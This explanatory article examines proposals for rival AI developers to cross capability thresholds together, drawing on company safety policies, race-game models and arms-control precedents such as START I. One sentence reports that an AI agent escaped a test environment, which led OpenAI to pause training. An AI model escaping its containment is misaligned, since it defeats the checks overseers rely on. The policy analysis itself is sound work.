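# Agreements for rival AI developers to cross capability thresholds together

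## Capability thresholds, the race to pass them, and what crossing together would mean

A joint crossing is an arrangement in which two or more rival AI developers pass the same level of capability within an agreed window of time, so that none of them gains by getting there first. It is one of several proposals for pacing AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast the strongest systems improve without halting development. As of December 2026, AI developers have no such mechanism in operation, but there are proposals, some of them from the heads of the competing companies. Developers also have precedents in arms control, cryptography and commerce, where parties who distrusted each other had to find ways to act at the same time.

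The parties to a joint crossing would be frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would cross a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a developer judges that a model needs new safeguards. Most thresholds come from the companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve such policies and lists thresholds in nine. The thresholds usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A California law, Senate Bill 53, also requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use.

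### Thresholds in company policy

The automation of AI research is the threshold that matters most in a race. A developer that passes it may enter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A small lead could then grow quickly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, sets this threshold at systems that could entirely take over the work of large, "top-tier teams of human researchers" or "dramatically accelerate" it. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend points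 to further acceleration.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at its High tier and during development for models at its Critical tier. For self-improvement, Critical means a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI would accept as evidence either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a comparable category for machine learning research among its "Critical Capability Levels".

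OpenAI has already crossed a Critical threshold alone, in cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level.

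Anthropic's second case requires progress to double, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up. Leaving aside their different baselines, a developer moving three times as fast as before would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. A company can also have trouble telling whether it has crossed its own threshold, which makes it hard for two rivals to promise to cross together. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. In July it revised the definition again, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

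A shared measure of capability would help, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities to appear once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies split words differently, which distorts comparisons. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each have a prediction error of 6 bits on the same word. A model that splits the word into two tokens scores 3 bits per token, while one that splits it into three scores 2 and looks closer to the limit. Scoring per character would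 remove that distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text and a tester they all trusted.

### Why developers hurry

Developers race to pass a capability threshold partly to gain a first-mover advantage. The first one past it can sell what nobody else has, attract money and staff, and, if the threshold is automated research, use the new system to help develop the next one.

Fear of what happens if rivals go ahead also drives the race, even for a developer that would happily give up the prize. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy drops that unconditional approach. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead,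 it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but the disadvantage it describes is real. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment, and that it described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

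So a developer may sincerely prefer that everyone wait, but still decline to wait when its rivals may not. Whether an agreement can persuade it to wait depends on which of the two motives explains its refusal.

### Holding, crossing on a date, and waiting for a rival

Developers could agree to hold below a threshold together until some condition is met. Under Pachocki's "common limits", they would commit to stay below a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed similar limits that would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The main attraction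 of a hold is that it ties progress to safety. But it doesn't settle who goes first once the condition is met, so developers could still race to cross the threshold when the hold ends.

If rival developers agree to cross a capability threshold together on a set date, they all pass it within the same window, and the order in which they do so no longer matters much. But the date will arrive whether or not anyone is ready, so if the parties want a safety condition, they have to add one, along with a rule for what happens when only some of them meet it.

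In the remaining arrangement, the leader waits at the threshold until a named rival is ready. The agreement must define "ready", which could mean that the rival has caught up in capability or that its safeguards are in place. Either way, the leader bears nearly all the burden, and the rival controls how long the wait lasts. The rival might work slowly, or report less progress than it has made and then pass the leader. The leader therefore needs detailed knowledge of the rival's programme, whereas under a hold it needs to know only that nobody has crossed the threshold.

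### Two developers and four numbers

Suppose developers A and B agree to cross a threshold on the same date, once both have their safeguards in place. Each then decides privately whether to keep the date or cross early. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cross early, they are unprepared and neither gains a lead, so each gets 1. If only one crosses early, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

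| | B keeps the date | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the date** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the date, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by keeping the date and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both rush and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the date.

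Trust would not make the agreement hold, because A would rush even if it were certain that B would keep the date. If A believes that B will keep the date with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from keeping it too and 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, from rushing. Rushing is therefore better by 1 for every value of *q*.

Moving at the same time doesn't stop A and B from rushing either. In this game they already choose simultaneously, each without seeing the other's choice, and they still rush. Agreeing on a date gives them something to promise but doesn't change the payoffs, so if the date is 1 June, each does best by crossing in May.

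Suppose the payoff for rushing while the other developer keeps the date falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because rushing brings a fine or because an unprepared system damages the company that built it. If the other payoffs stay the same, A's best choice is now to do whatever B does, since 3 beats 2 if B keeps the date and 1 beats 0 if B rushes. This is an assurance game, with two stable outcomes in which either both keep the date or both rush. If *q* is the probability that B keeps the date, keeping it is still worth 3*q* to A, but rushing is worth only 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Keeping the date is therefore the better choice whenever *q* is above one half. A's only remaining reason to rush is the fear that B will, so good evidence that B will keep the date is enough to stop A from rushing. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, could therefore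 sustain this agreement without any further punishment, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would have to lead to some consequence for the cheat.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses that label because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would rather jump ahead than cross together, which is much harder to observe. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A developer in an assurance game would say this, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted its rivals to slow down. Developers also have to guess their rivals' payoffs. If A would rather cross together but thinks B would rather jump ahead, A expects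 B to rush and so rushes too.

### The danger that remains

Two developers who rush at the same speed also cross together, but they get only 1 each, as the bottom right of the table shows. The payoff of 3 comes from being prepared, and crossing at the same time adds nothing to it. A joint crossing can remove the first-mover advantage, and with it a reason to cut corners, but it makes the technology beyond the threshold no less dangerous. It would also result in at least two such systems, instead of the one a lone leader would have had.

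In its recommendations to the whole industry, Anthropic says a developer prepared for the automated research threshold should be able to argue strongly that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to do catastrophic harm. Agreeing on a date may give developers time to work out these arguments, but they would still have to make them. An agreement would directly ease another requirement, which is security. Anthropic recommends that companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the most capable thieves they could plausibly face, but developers inside a credible safety regime would not have to count each other among those thieves.

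### Four questions for any agreement

Four factors determine whether an agreement can get from the first game to the second, or survive in the first: whether the parties can divide the step into smaller ones, whether they can reverse it, how soon they see cheating, and how much a cheater loses by cheating. These factors apply to missiles and signatures as much as to AI models.

Dividing the crossing into stages reduces the gain from each betrayal. If there are ten equal stages, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, A gets 0.4 by jumping ahead at stage one instead of 0.3 by waiting. B notices, both rush through the other nine stages at 0.1 apiece, and A finishes with 1.3 instead of the 3 it would have earned by waiting throughout. The last stage is the most vulnerable because B has no later stage in which to retaliate. If both sides expect cheating there, they have less reason to cooperate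 at the stage before, and cooperation can break down at every earlier stage in the same way. A penalty slightly above 0.1 at the last stage would prevent this, whereas an undivided crossing would need a penalty above 1. Some steps are hard to divide evenly, though. If the first stage of automated research speeds up all the later ones, it is worth far more than a tenth of the total.

Reversal limits the harm to a developer that kept the agreement. If the developer that crossed early has to go back, its payoff of 4 is temporary, and so is the other's payoff of 0. But reversal is incomplete, because even if a developer deletes a model, its staff will still know how they trained it.

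The detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery. Suppose B has a chance *p* of seeing A's jump early enough to rush as well, which brings both payoffs down to 1. Jumping is then worth 4 − 3*p* to A, which falls below 3 once *p* passes one third. On these numbers, fairly poor monitoring would be enough, provided it is quick. Monitoring that catches every breach but reports it only after the lead has become decisive leaves *p* at zero.

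A large enough penalty can make up for slow detection. If discovery is certain, any penalty above 1 makes jumping worse than keeping the date. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is everything the jumper won. Altman and Brockman's proposal gives no figure for the penalty yet. Constantin reported that they did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't.

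## What models of a race between developers predict

The two-by-two games start from invented payoffs, but economists and political scientists have also built models that derive payoffs from profits, speed and the risk of disaster. These models can be used to work out when developers would hold back and what they would need to know about each other. None of them includes an agreement to cross a capability threshold on a common date, although one from September 2026 comes close.

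### Stopping alone and stopping together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and examines why such an agreement is hard to get.

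In their model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that has stopped goes on earning from what it has already built. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and the risk depends only on the more advanced technology. A firm that stops alone therefore loses ground to its rival without escaping the danger. If *π*(*s*) is a firm's profit at time *s*, *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future and Λ(*s*) is the risk accumulated by then, the firm's expected payoff is

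*U* = ∫₀^∞ exp(−*rs* − Λ(*s*)) *π*(*s*) d*s*

A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as a little more development adds a larger percentage to its profits than it adds to the chance of losing them all. If *m*(*x*, *y*) is that percentage gain when the firm's technology is at *x* and its rival's is at *y*, and *λ*(*x*) is the hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, then the firm stops once *m*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *λ*(*x*).

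This rule gives a floor and a ceiling for how far the technology goes when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The floor is the first level *t* at which *m*(*t*, 0) ≤ *λ*(*t*), where a monopolist would stop. The ceiling is the first level at which *m*(*t*, *t*) ≤ *λ*(*t*), where a firm would stop if its equally advanced rival stood still. At the ceiling, if one firm stops, it is no longer worthwhile for the other to continue, so either can stop without being overtaken. Below the ceiling, a firm whose rival stops would rather go a bit further alone. The two firms therefore stop together only at the ceiling, and if they stop earlier, they do so at different times. An agreement to stop together sooner would need a penalty to enforce it.

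Firms can run a high risk of disaster before they reach the ceiling. In one example, two firms divide a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of *e* to the 0.4 with each unit of technology. If they always split the market evenly, they stop at a technology level of about 1.0, having run a 22% risk of disaster. If the split depends fairly strongly on who is ahead, the ceiling rises to about 3.5, and the risk of disaster on the way there rises to 78%. Both firms are rational and can see exactly what the other is doing, but they run the risk because they count only their own lost profits and care about relative position.

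Real firms may not notice at once that a rival has stopped. To study the delay, Fudenberg and Koh let profits grow at a rate *α* with a firm's own technology and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's, and hold the hazard constant at a level above *α*. For each unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are then worth

- 1/*r* if both firms stop now,
- 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) if both race forever,
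- 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) if one stops and the other never notices.

With their figures (*r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25), these come to 10, 1.18 and 0.74, which makes this an assurance game. Racing forever can be an equilibrium only if firms detect a stop at a rate below *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), which here means an average detection lag of more than 15 units of time. Disaster arrives after 1 unit on average, so a firm would stop first even if its rival had only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster struck. It would accept such slow detection because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But each firm would still rather stop second, so both delay stopping until after they pass the ceiling. With fast monitoring, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the detection lag.

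Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. With an average lag of 2, a firm will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to be rational. If both are due to stop on the same date, about 9% is enough. A common date can therefore roughly halve the trust rivals need, which is an argument for acting at the same time.

Faster monitoring can undo that advantage, because a firm then loses little by letting the date pass and stopping only after it has checked that its rival stopped. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at 8%, stopping on a common date works while the average lag is above 2.3. Between 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will follow quickly. An agreement that only partly speeds up monitoring might therefore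 do worse than one that leaves it unchanged, at least between parties who trust each other this little.

### What rivals should know about each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, the information developers receive is about whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to the Precipice*, an older paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models information about how capable rivals are, which makes the race more dangerous. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the AI. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

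If every team knows every ability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because the second team would overtake it if it took more care. If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, each chooses *μ*/(*en*), again up to 1. A team that knows only its own ability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Averaging over all the abilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

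| | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Sharing what each team knows about itself raises the risk in the first row but lowers it in the last, where the teams are less hostile and ability matters little compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

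The result depends on each team choosing only once. Teams can't see a rival cut corners and then respond, so information can't help them enforce an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022) make this objection in *The IAEA Solution* and add that real developers don't know exactly how much more they must do to win. In Armstrong's model, a team can be certain of overtaking a close rival by taking slightly more risk, which makes cutting corners far more tempting than it might be in practice.

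Some experimental evidence supports the worry, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game, and their choices depended on their position and on what their rivals did. Their general appetite for risk did not predict whether they would choose the unsafe option, and they did not behave significantly differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. The theoretical paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a moratorium between two countries would be stable in more cases if the countries were less sure who was ahead, although its model does not include that uncertainty.

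The effect of an agreement that requires disclosure depends on which facts the parties disclose. A developer is reassured to learn that a rival has kept to a limit, but may hurry if it learns that the rival is only one month behind. An inspector could report only whether each party is complying and keep the details of its progress confidential. That would suit an agreement to hold or to cross on a fixed date, but not one in which the leader waits for a named rival. A common measure of capability, such as the perplexity score that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, could also lead developers to hurry if they can see each other's scores.

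### How far apart the rivals can be

In Armstrong's model with full information, the closest races are the most dangerous. Yet a rival close behind also gives the leader a reason to bargain, and Stafford and Trager worked out when the bargain would hold. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, make AI discoveries one at a time. One discovery will bring "transformative AI" and give the state that makes it a lasting advantage, but neither state knows which discovery it will be. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides.

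Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative step for itself. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

The laggard accepts the pact only if it is far enough behind to have poor prospects in a race. When ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their main example, the pact holds when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader won't share.

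Lowering the stakes doesn't necessarily help. In the same example, losing the race lowers a developer's payoff by 4 in every later period. If that loss falls to 1, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to make sacrifices to avoid one. The outcome also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up or accepts the pact, so any sufficiently large gap prevents a race. If they are worth a great deal, both sides keep racing whatever the gap.

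Sharing discoveries can sustain an agreement in some cases where cash payments can't. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing before then, so the leader won't pay in the first place. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. For some parameter values, the agreement can hold even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching in secret, or when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, the leader shares on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery. Stafford and Trager did not test a case with both problems at once.

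Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The superpowers' draft simply barred other states from nuclear weapons. Those states, several of which American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the record is mixed, since some research finds that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. Their model has a similar risk, because every discovery the leader shares brings the laggard closer to transformative AI.

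Under this pact, the laggard agrees to let its rival cross the threshold alone instead of crossing together. In the model, the loser of a race is permanently worse off. The pact might suit a state with little hope of winning, but if two companies were a few months apart, the one behind would prefer to race.

### Punishing everyone, or only those who signed

An authority could punish every developer that cuts corners, or only those that had promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two policies in a model where 100 developers race in pairs for a large prize. Working safely is slower and costs more. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The developers don't plan ahead but tend to copy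 whoever is doing well, so the more successful strategies spread over time.

Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only if they escape disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p*, both do better by being unsafe when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, that is, when *p* is below one third. When *p* is above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads by itself. Between those values, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe. If unsafe developers are *s* times as fast, this middle range runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), so regulators would have to know both the speed and the risk to punish unsafe behaviour only where that helps.

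In the model, punishment slows the offender, and also the punisher if a competitor carries it out. When it slows offenders a lot and punishers little, punishing all unsafe developers also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below one third, which Han and colleagues count as useful innovation. In their alternative, two developers may promise each other to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it is punished.

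Developers that refuse to sign go unpunished, but they have a reason to sign when rivals use a strategy of working safely with fellow signatories, punishing those that cheat, and working unsafely against anyone who refuses. This strategy dominates in the lower part of the middle range of risk, while at higher risks developers that are safe without any promise do best. At low risks, most refuse to sign and accept the danger. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat anyway. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

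The case against general sanctions depends heavily on the model's assumption that only the developer that took the risk loses its winnings in a disaster. If the disaster also struck its rivals or the public, the range in which recklessness benefits everyone would shrink, and a developer that honestly declined to sign could still do enormous harm. The conditional promise is more useful for a joint crossing, because a developer can make it without exposing itself to a rival that makes no promise. The model also lets developers that reach the target together share the prize, but they arrive together because they moved at the same speed, without ever agreeing on a time.

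### A leader that waits

*Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) includes agreed capability milestones, with staged deployment to keep developers in step. Young puts the probability that a developer defects at no more than 1/(1 + *aξτ*), where *a* is the frequency of audits, *ξ* the severity of the penalty and *τ* the time until the next milestone. But Young supports the formula with an intuition instead of deriving it from the developers' choices. Under the formula, doubling the time between milestones lowers the limit as much as doubling the penalty does. This is hard to accept, since more time between milestones also gives a developer that defects longer to get ahead.

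*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the sequel to *Racing to Ruin*, comes closest to predicting a joint crossing from the developers' own interests. Firms can now pause and resume, and each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above it. In the paper's "pacing profile", a leader at the threshold advances at speed *g* while the follower races to catch up. A leader above the threshold may pause. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance at speed *g* and reach every new level of capability together.

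Whether they do so depends on the hazard. When both firms race instead of moving at speed *g*, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *α* and *β* again measure the effects of a firm's own technology and its rival's. If the hazard is below that amount, lasting joint restraint fails. A firm whose rival will always race adds (1 − *g*)*α* to its profit growth by racing too, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above that higher amount. If the hazard is between these boundaries, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard changes with the technology, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

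In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead. The leader will wait if it expects the follower to join it in pacing. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting earns it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit and racing at once earns it 0.3448, a difference of 1.5%, which is enough to make it race. The follower has good reason to hurry, because a larger gap makes the leader less willing to wait. This partly answers the fear that a rival would delay while the leader waited. But if safety lags too far behind the technology, the leader races on and keeps its lead.

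Even this model lacks the kind of capability threshold that matters most. Technology advances smoothly and no firm can move faster than speed 1, so the model leaves out the jump in speed that automated research might bring. Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, and that threshold keeps rising whether or not anyone invests in safety.

In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh allow for secret cheating. Each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag, and a firm that discovers cheating races from then on. The following example uses the same profit figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, with one unit of time being what a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, their formula implies that cheating becomes worthwhile once the lag exceeds 0.09 units. At 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61 units, because the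 race that cheating would start is worse for the cheating firm. Below 0.5, joint pacing cannot hold however short the lag, and at 1 or above it can survive any lag.

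## Missiles and chemical weapons: reductions made in phases

The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would gain a secret lead in nuclear weapons, but they still reversed part of their arms race together. Neither would have destroyed thousands of missiles on a promise that the other would follow, so they made the reductions in phases. Each phase ended with a ceiling, and inspectors counted what was left. The Chemical Weapons Convention later set a similar timetable for destroying nerve agents and mustard gas. A joint crossing would add capabilities rather than remove weapons, but it would also require rivals to move together while each worries that the other is cheating.

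### START I: three ceilings in seven years

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991, when each country had roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads. The text, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, sets three deadlines, counted from the treaty's entry into force.

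| Months after entry into force | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | Warheads | Warheads on missiles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 60 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 84 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Both countries had the same ceilings, so the one with more weapons had to destroy more. Only the Soviet Union had "heavy" missiles, the treaty's term for very large ones. According to a treaty summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians, the Soviet Union agreed in a side letter to eliminate 22 heavy missile launchers a year for seven years, a total of 154, or half the force.

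Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside it, so the negotiators wrote rules for counting what was visible. Every deployed launcher counts as holding a missile, and every missile of an existing type counts as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. A new silo counts once builders have poured its concrete or a year after they begin digging, whichever comes first. The totals may not match what a particular missile carries, but both countries can calculate them from the same facts.

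The treaty doesn't assign its inspections to particular phases. Inspectors may check the opening inventory, later updates to it, new facilities and the elimination of weapons. They may also examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carries more warheads than the database lists, and return to closed sites to check that nobody is using them again. Neither country may interfere with the other's satellites. Each must broadcast the data from its missile tests, except that it may encrypt or withhold data from up to eleven tests a year. A launcher or bomber counts toward the treaty's limits until its owner has eliminated it by the agreed procedure. At each deadline, a country could compare its rival's reports with its own satellite and inspection findings.

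The Soviet Union broke up five months after START I was signed. Its successor states joined the treaty through the Lisbon Protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol also arranged for their strategic warheads to go to Russia or be destroyed. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, and both the United States and Russia were below the final ceilings by the seven-year deadline in December 2001.

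START II would have continued the reductions in two further phases, starting with a limit of 3,800 to 4,250 warheads for each country. It never took effect, and its timetable collapsed without either country breaking a reduction deadline. NTI's page on START II records that Russia abandoned the treaty on 14 June 2002, blaming the United States for failing to ratify it and for withdrawing from a different treaty that limited missile defences.

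### The chemical weapons deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. Its Verification Annex required members to destroy at least 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons [OPCW], *A. Declarations*). Members had to destroy less dangerous chemicals and empty munitions in equal annual instalments by the end of year five.

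The annex bases this order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out" but doesn't define the phrase. A 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never entered into force, contained a strict version. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writing at the time, both countries would cut their declared stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes by 2002, however much they had at the start. Equal percentage cuts have a weaker levelling effect. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If each had destroyed exactly 45%, the gap would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600, but Russia would still have had ten tonnes for every seven American ones, and the stocks would have become equal only when both reached zero.

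Inspection was much closer than under START I. OPCW inspectors could stay at a destruction plant for as long as it was operating, watch the weapons arrive, tag them for sampling and check what came out. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirmed the quantity the country said it had destroyed. The annex defines destruction as a process that makes the chemicals unsuitable for weapons in "an essentially irreversible way".

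The two largest holders, Russia and the United States, both missed deadlines. Russia had not destroyed even 1% of its stockpile by April 2000 and reached that level only in 2003. The United States reached 45% about three years late. A member could ask for more time on an interim deadline, but that did not postpone the next one. The final deadline could be extended by at most five years, to April 2012, and neither country finished by then. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 26 years after the convention took effect.

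Money was short in Russia, and in both countries people living near the planned plants worried about their safety. Tracy (2022), in *Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament*, points out that destroying a stockpile is difficult more generally because a country has to give unfamiliar work to organisations whose job was to maintain it, whereas it can obey a ban on building weapons by doing nothing. Other members could see the delays and the reasons for them, and responded by requiring regular progress reports and planned completion dates. No member used the delays as grounds to stop destroying its own weapons.

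But inspectors could count only what a country had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, which Russia denied.

### Why small steps can hold where a large one fails

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other is tempted not to, so neither wants to go first. If they divide their donations into many small contributions and take turns, each can stop as soon as the other does, and "no one ever need risk more than one small contribution at a time".

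Suppose two countries take a series of matching steps. Let *v*(*k*) be what each country gains, net of its own sacrifice, when both take step *k*. Let *g*(*k*) be the extra it gains by skipping its own part while the other goes ahead. Each country values a gain one step later at *δ* times the same gain now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. If one country cheats, the other takes no further steps, but neither can undo the steps it has already taken.

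A country that keeps to the agreement gets *v*(*k*) + *δv*(*k*+1) + *δ*²*v*(*k*+2) and so on to the end. A country that cheats at step *k* gets *v*(*k*) + *g*(*k*) and nothing afterwards. It is therefore willing to keep to the agreement as long as

*g*(*k*) ≤ *δv*(*k*+1) + *δ*²*v*(*k*+2) + …

In words, the gain from cheating now must not exceed the discounted value of the cooperation still to come.

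Suppose each country has 100 missiles. Each missile a country destroys lowers its payoff by 1, and each one its rival destroys raises it by 2. If both destroy 20, each gains 20, and a country that secretly keeps its 20 gains another 20. With these values, neither country benefits from cheating in a step if the number of missiles in that step is no larger than the discounted number to be destroyed in later steps. If the countries agree to destroy all 100 at once, each can gain an extra 100 by cheating and has no future cooperation to lose. The table shows two ways to divide the 100 missiles into five steps, with *δ* at 0.9.

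| Step | Equal steps: missiles | Value still to come | Shrinking steps: missiles | Value still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 61.9 | 47 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 48.8 | 26 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 34.2 | 14 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 18.0 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When everyone knows that step 5 is the last, a country can save 20 by not cooperating there and has nothing left to lose. Cooperation therefore fails at step 5, and then at each earlier step back to the first, as it did in the ten-stage crossing. The first three equal steps look safe in the table because a country would give up at least 34 to save 20, but those values are correct only if the later steps will happen.

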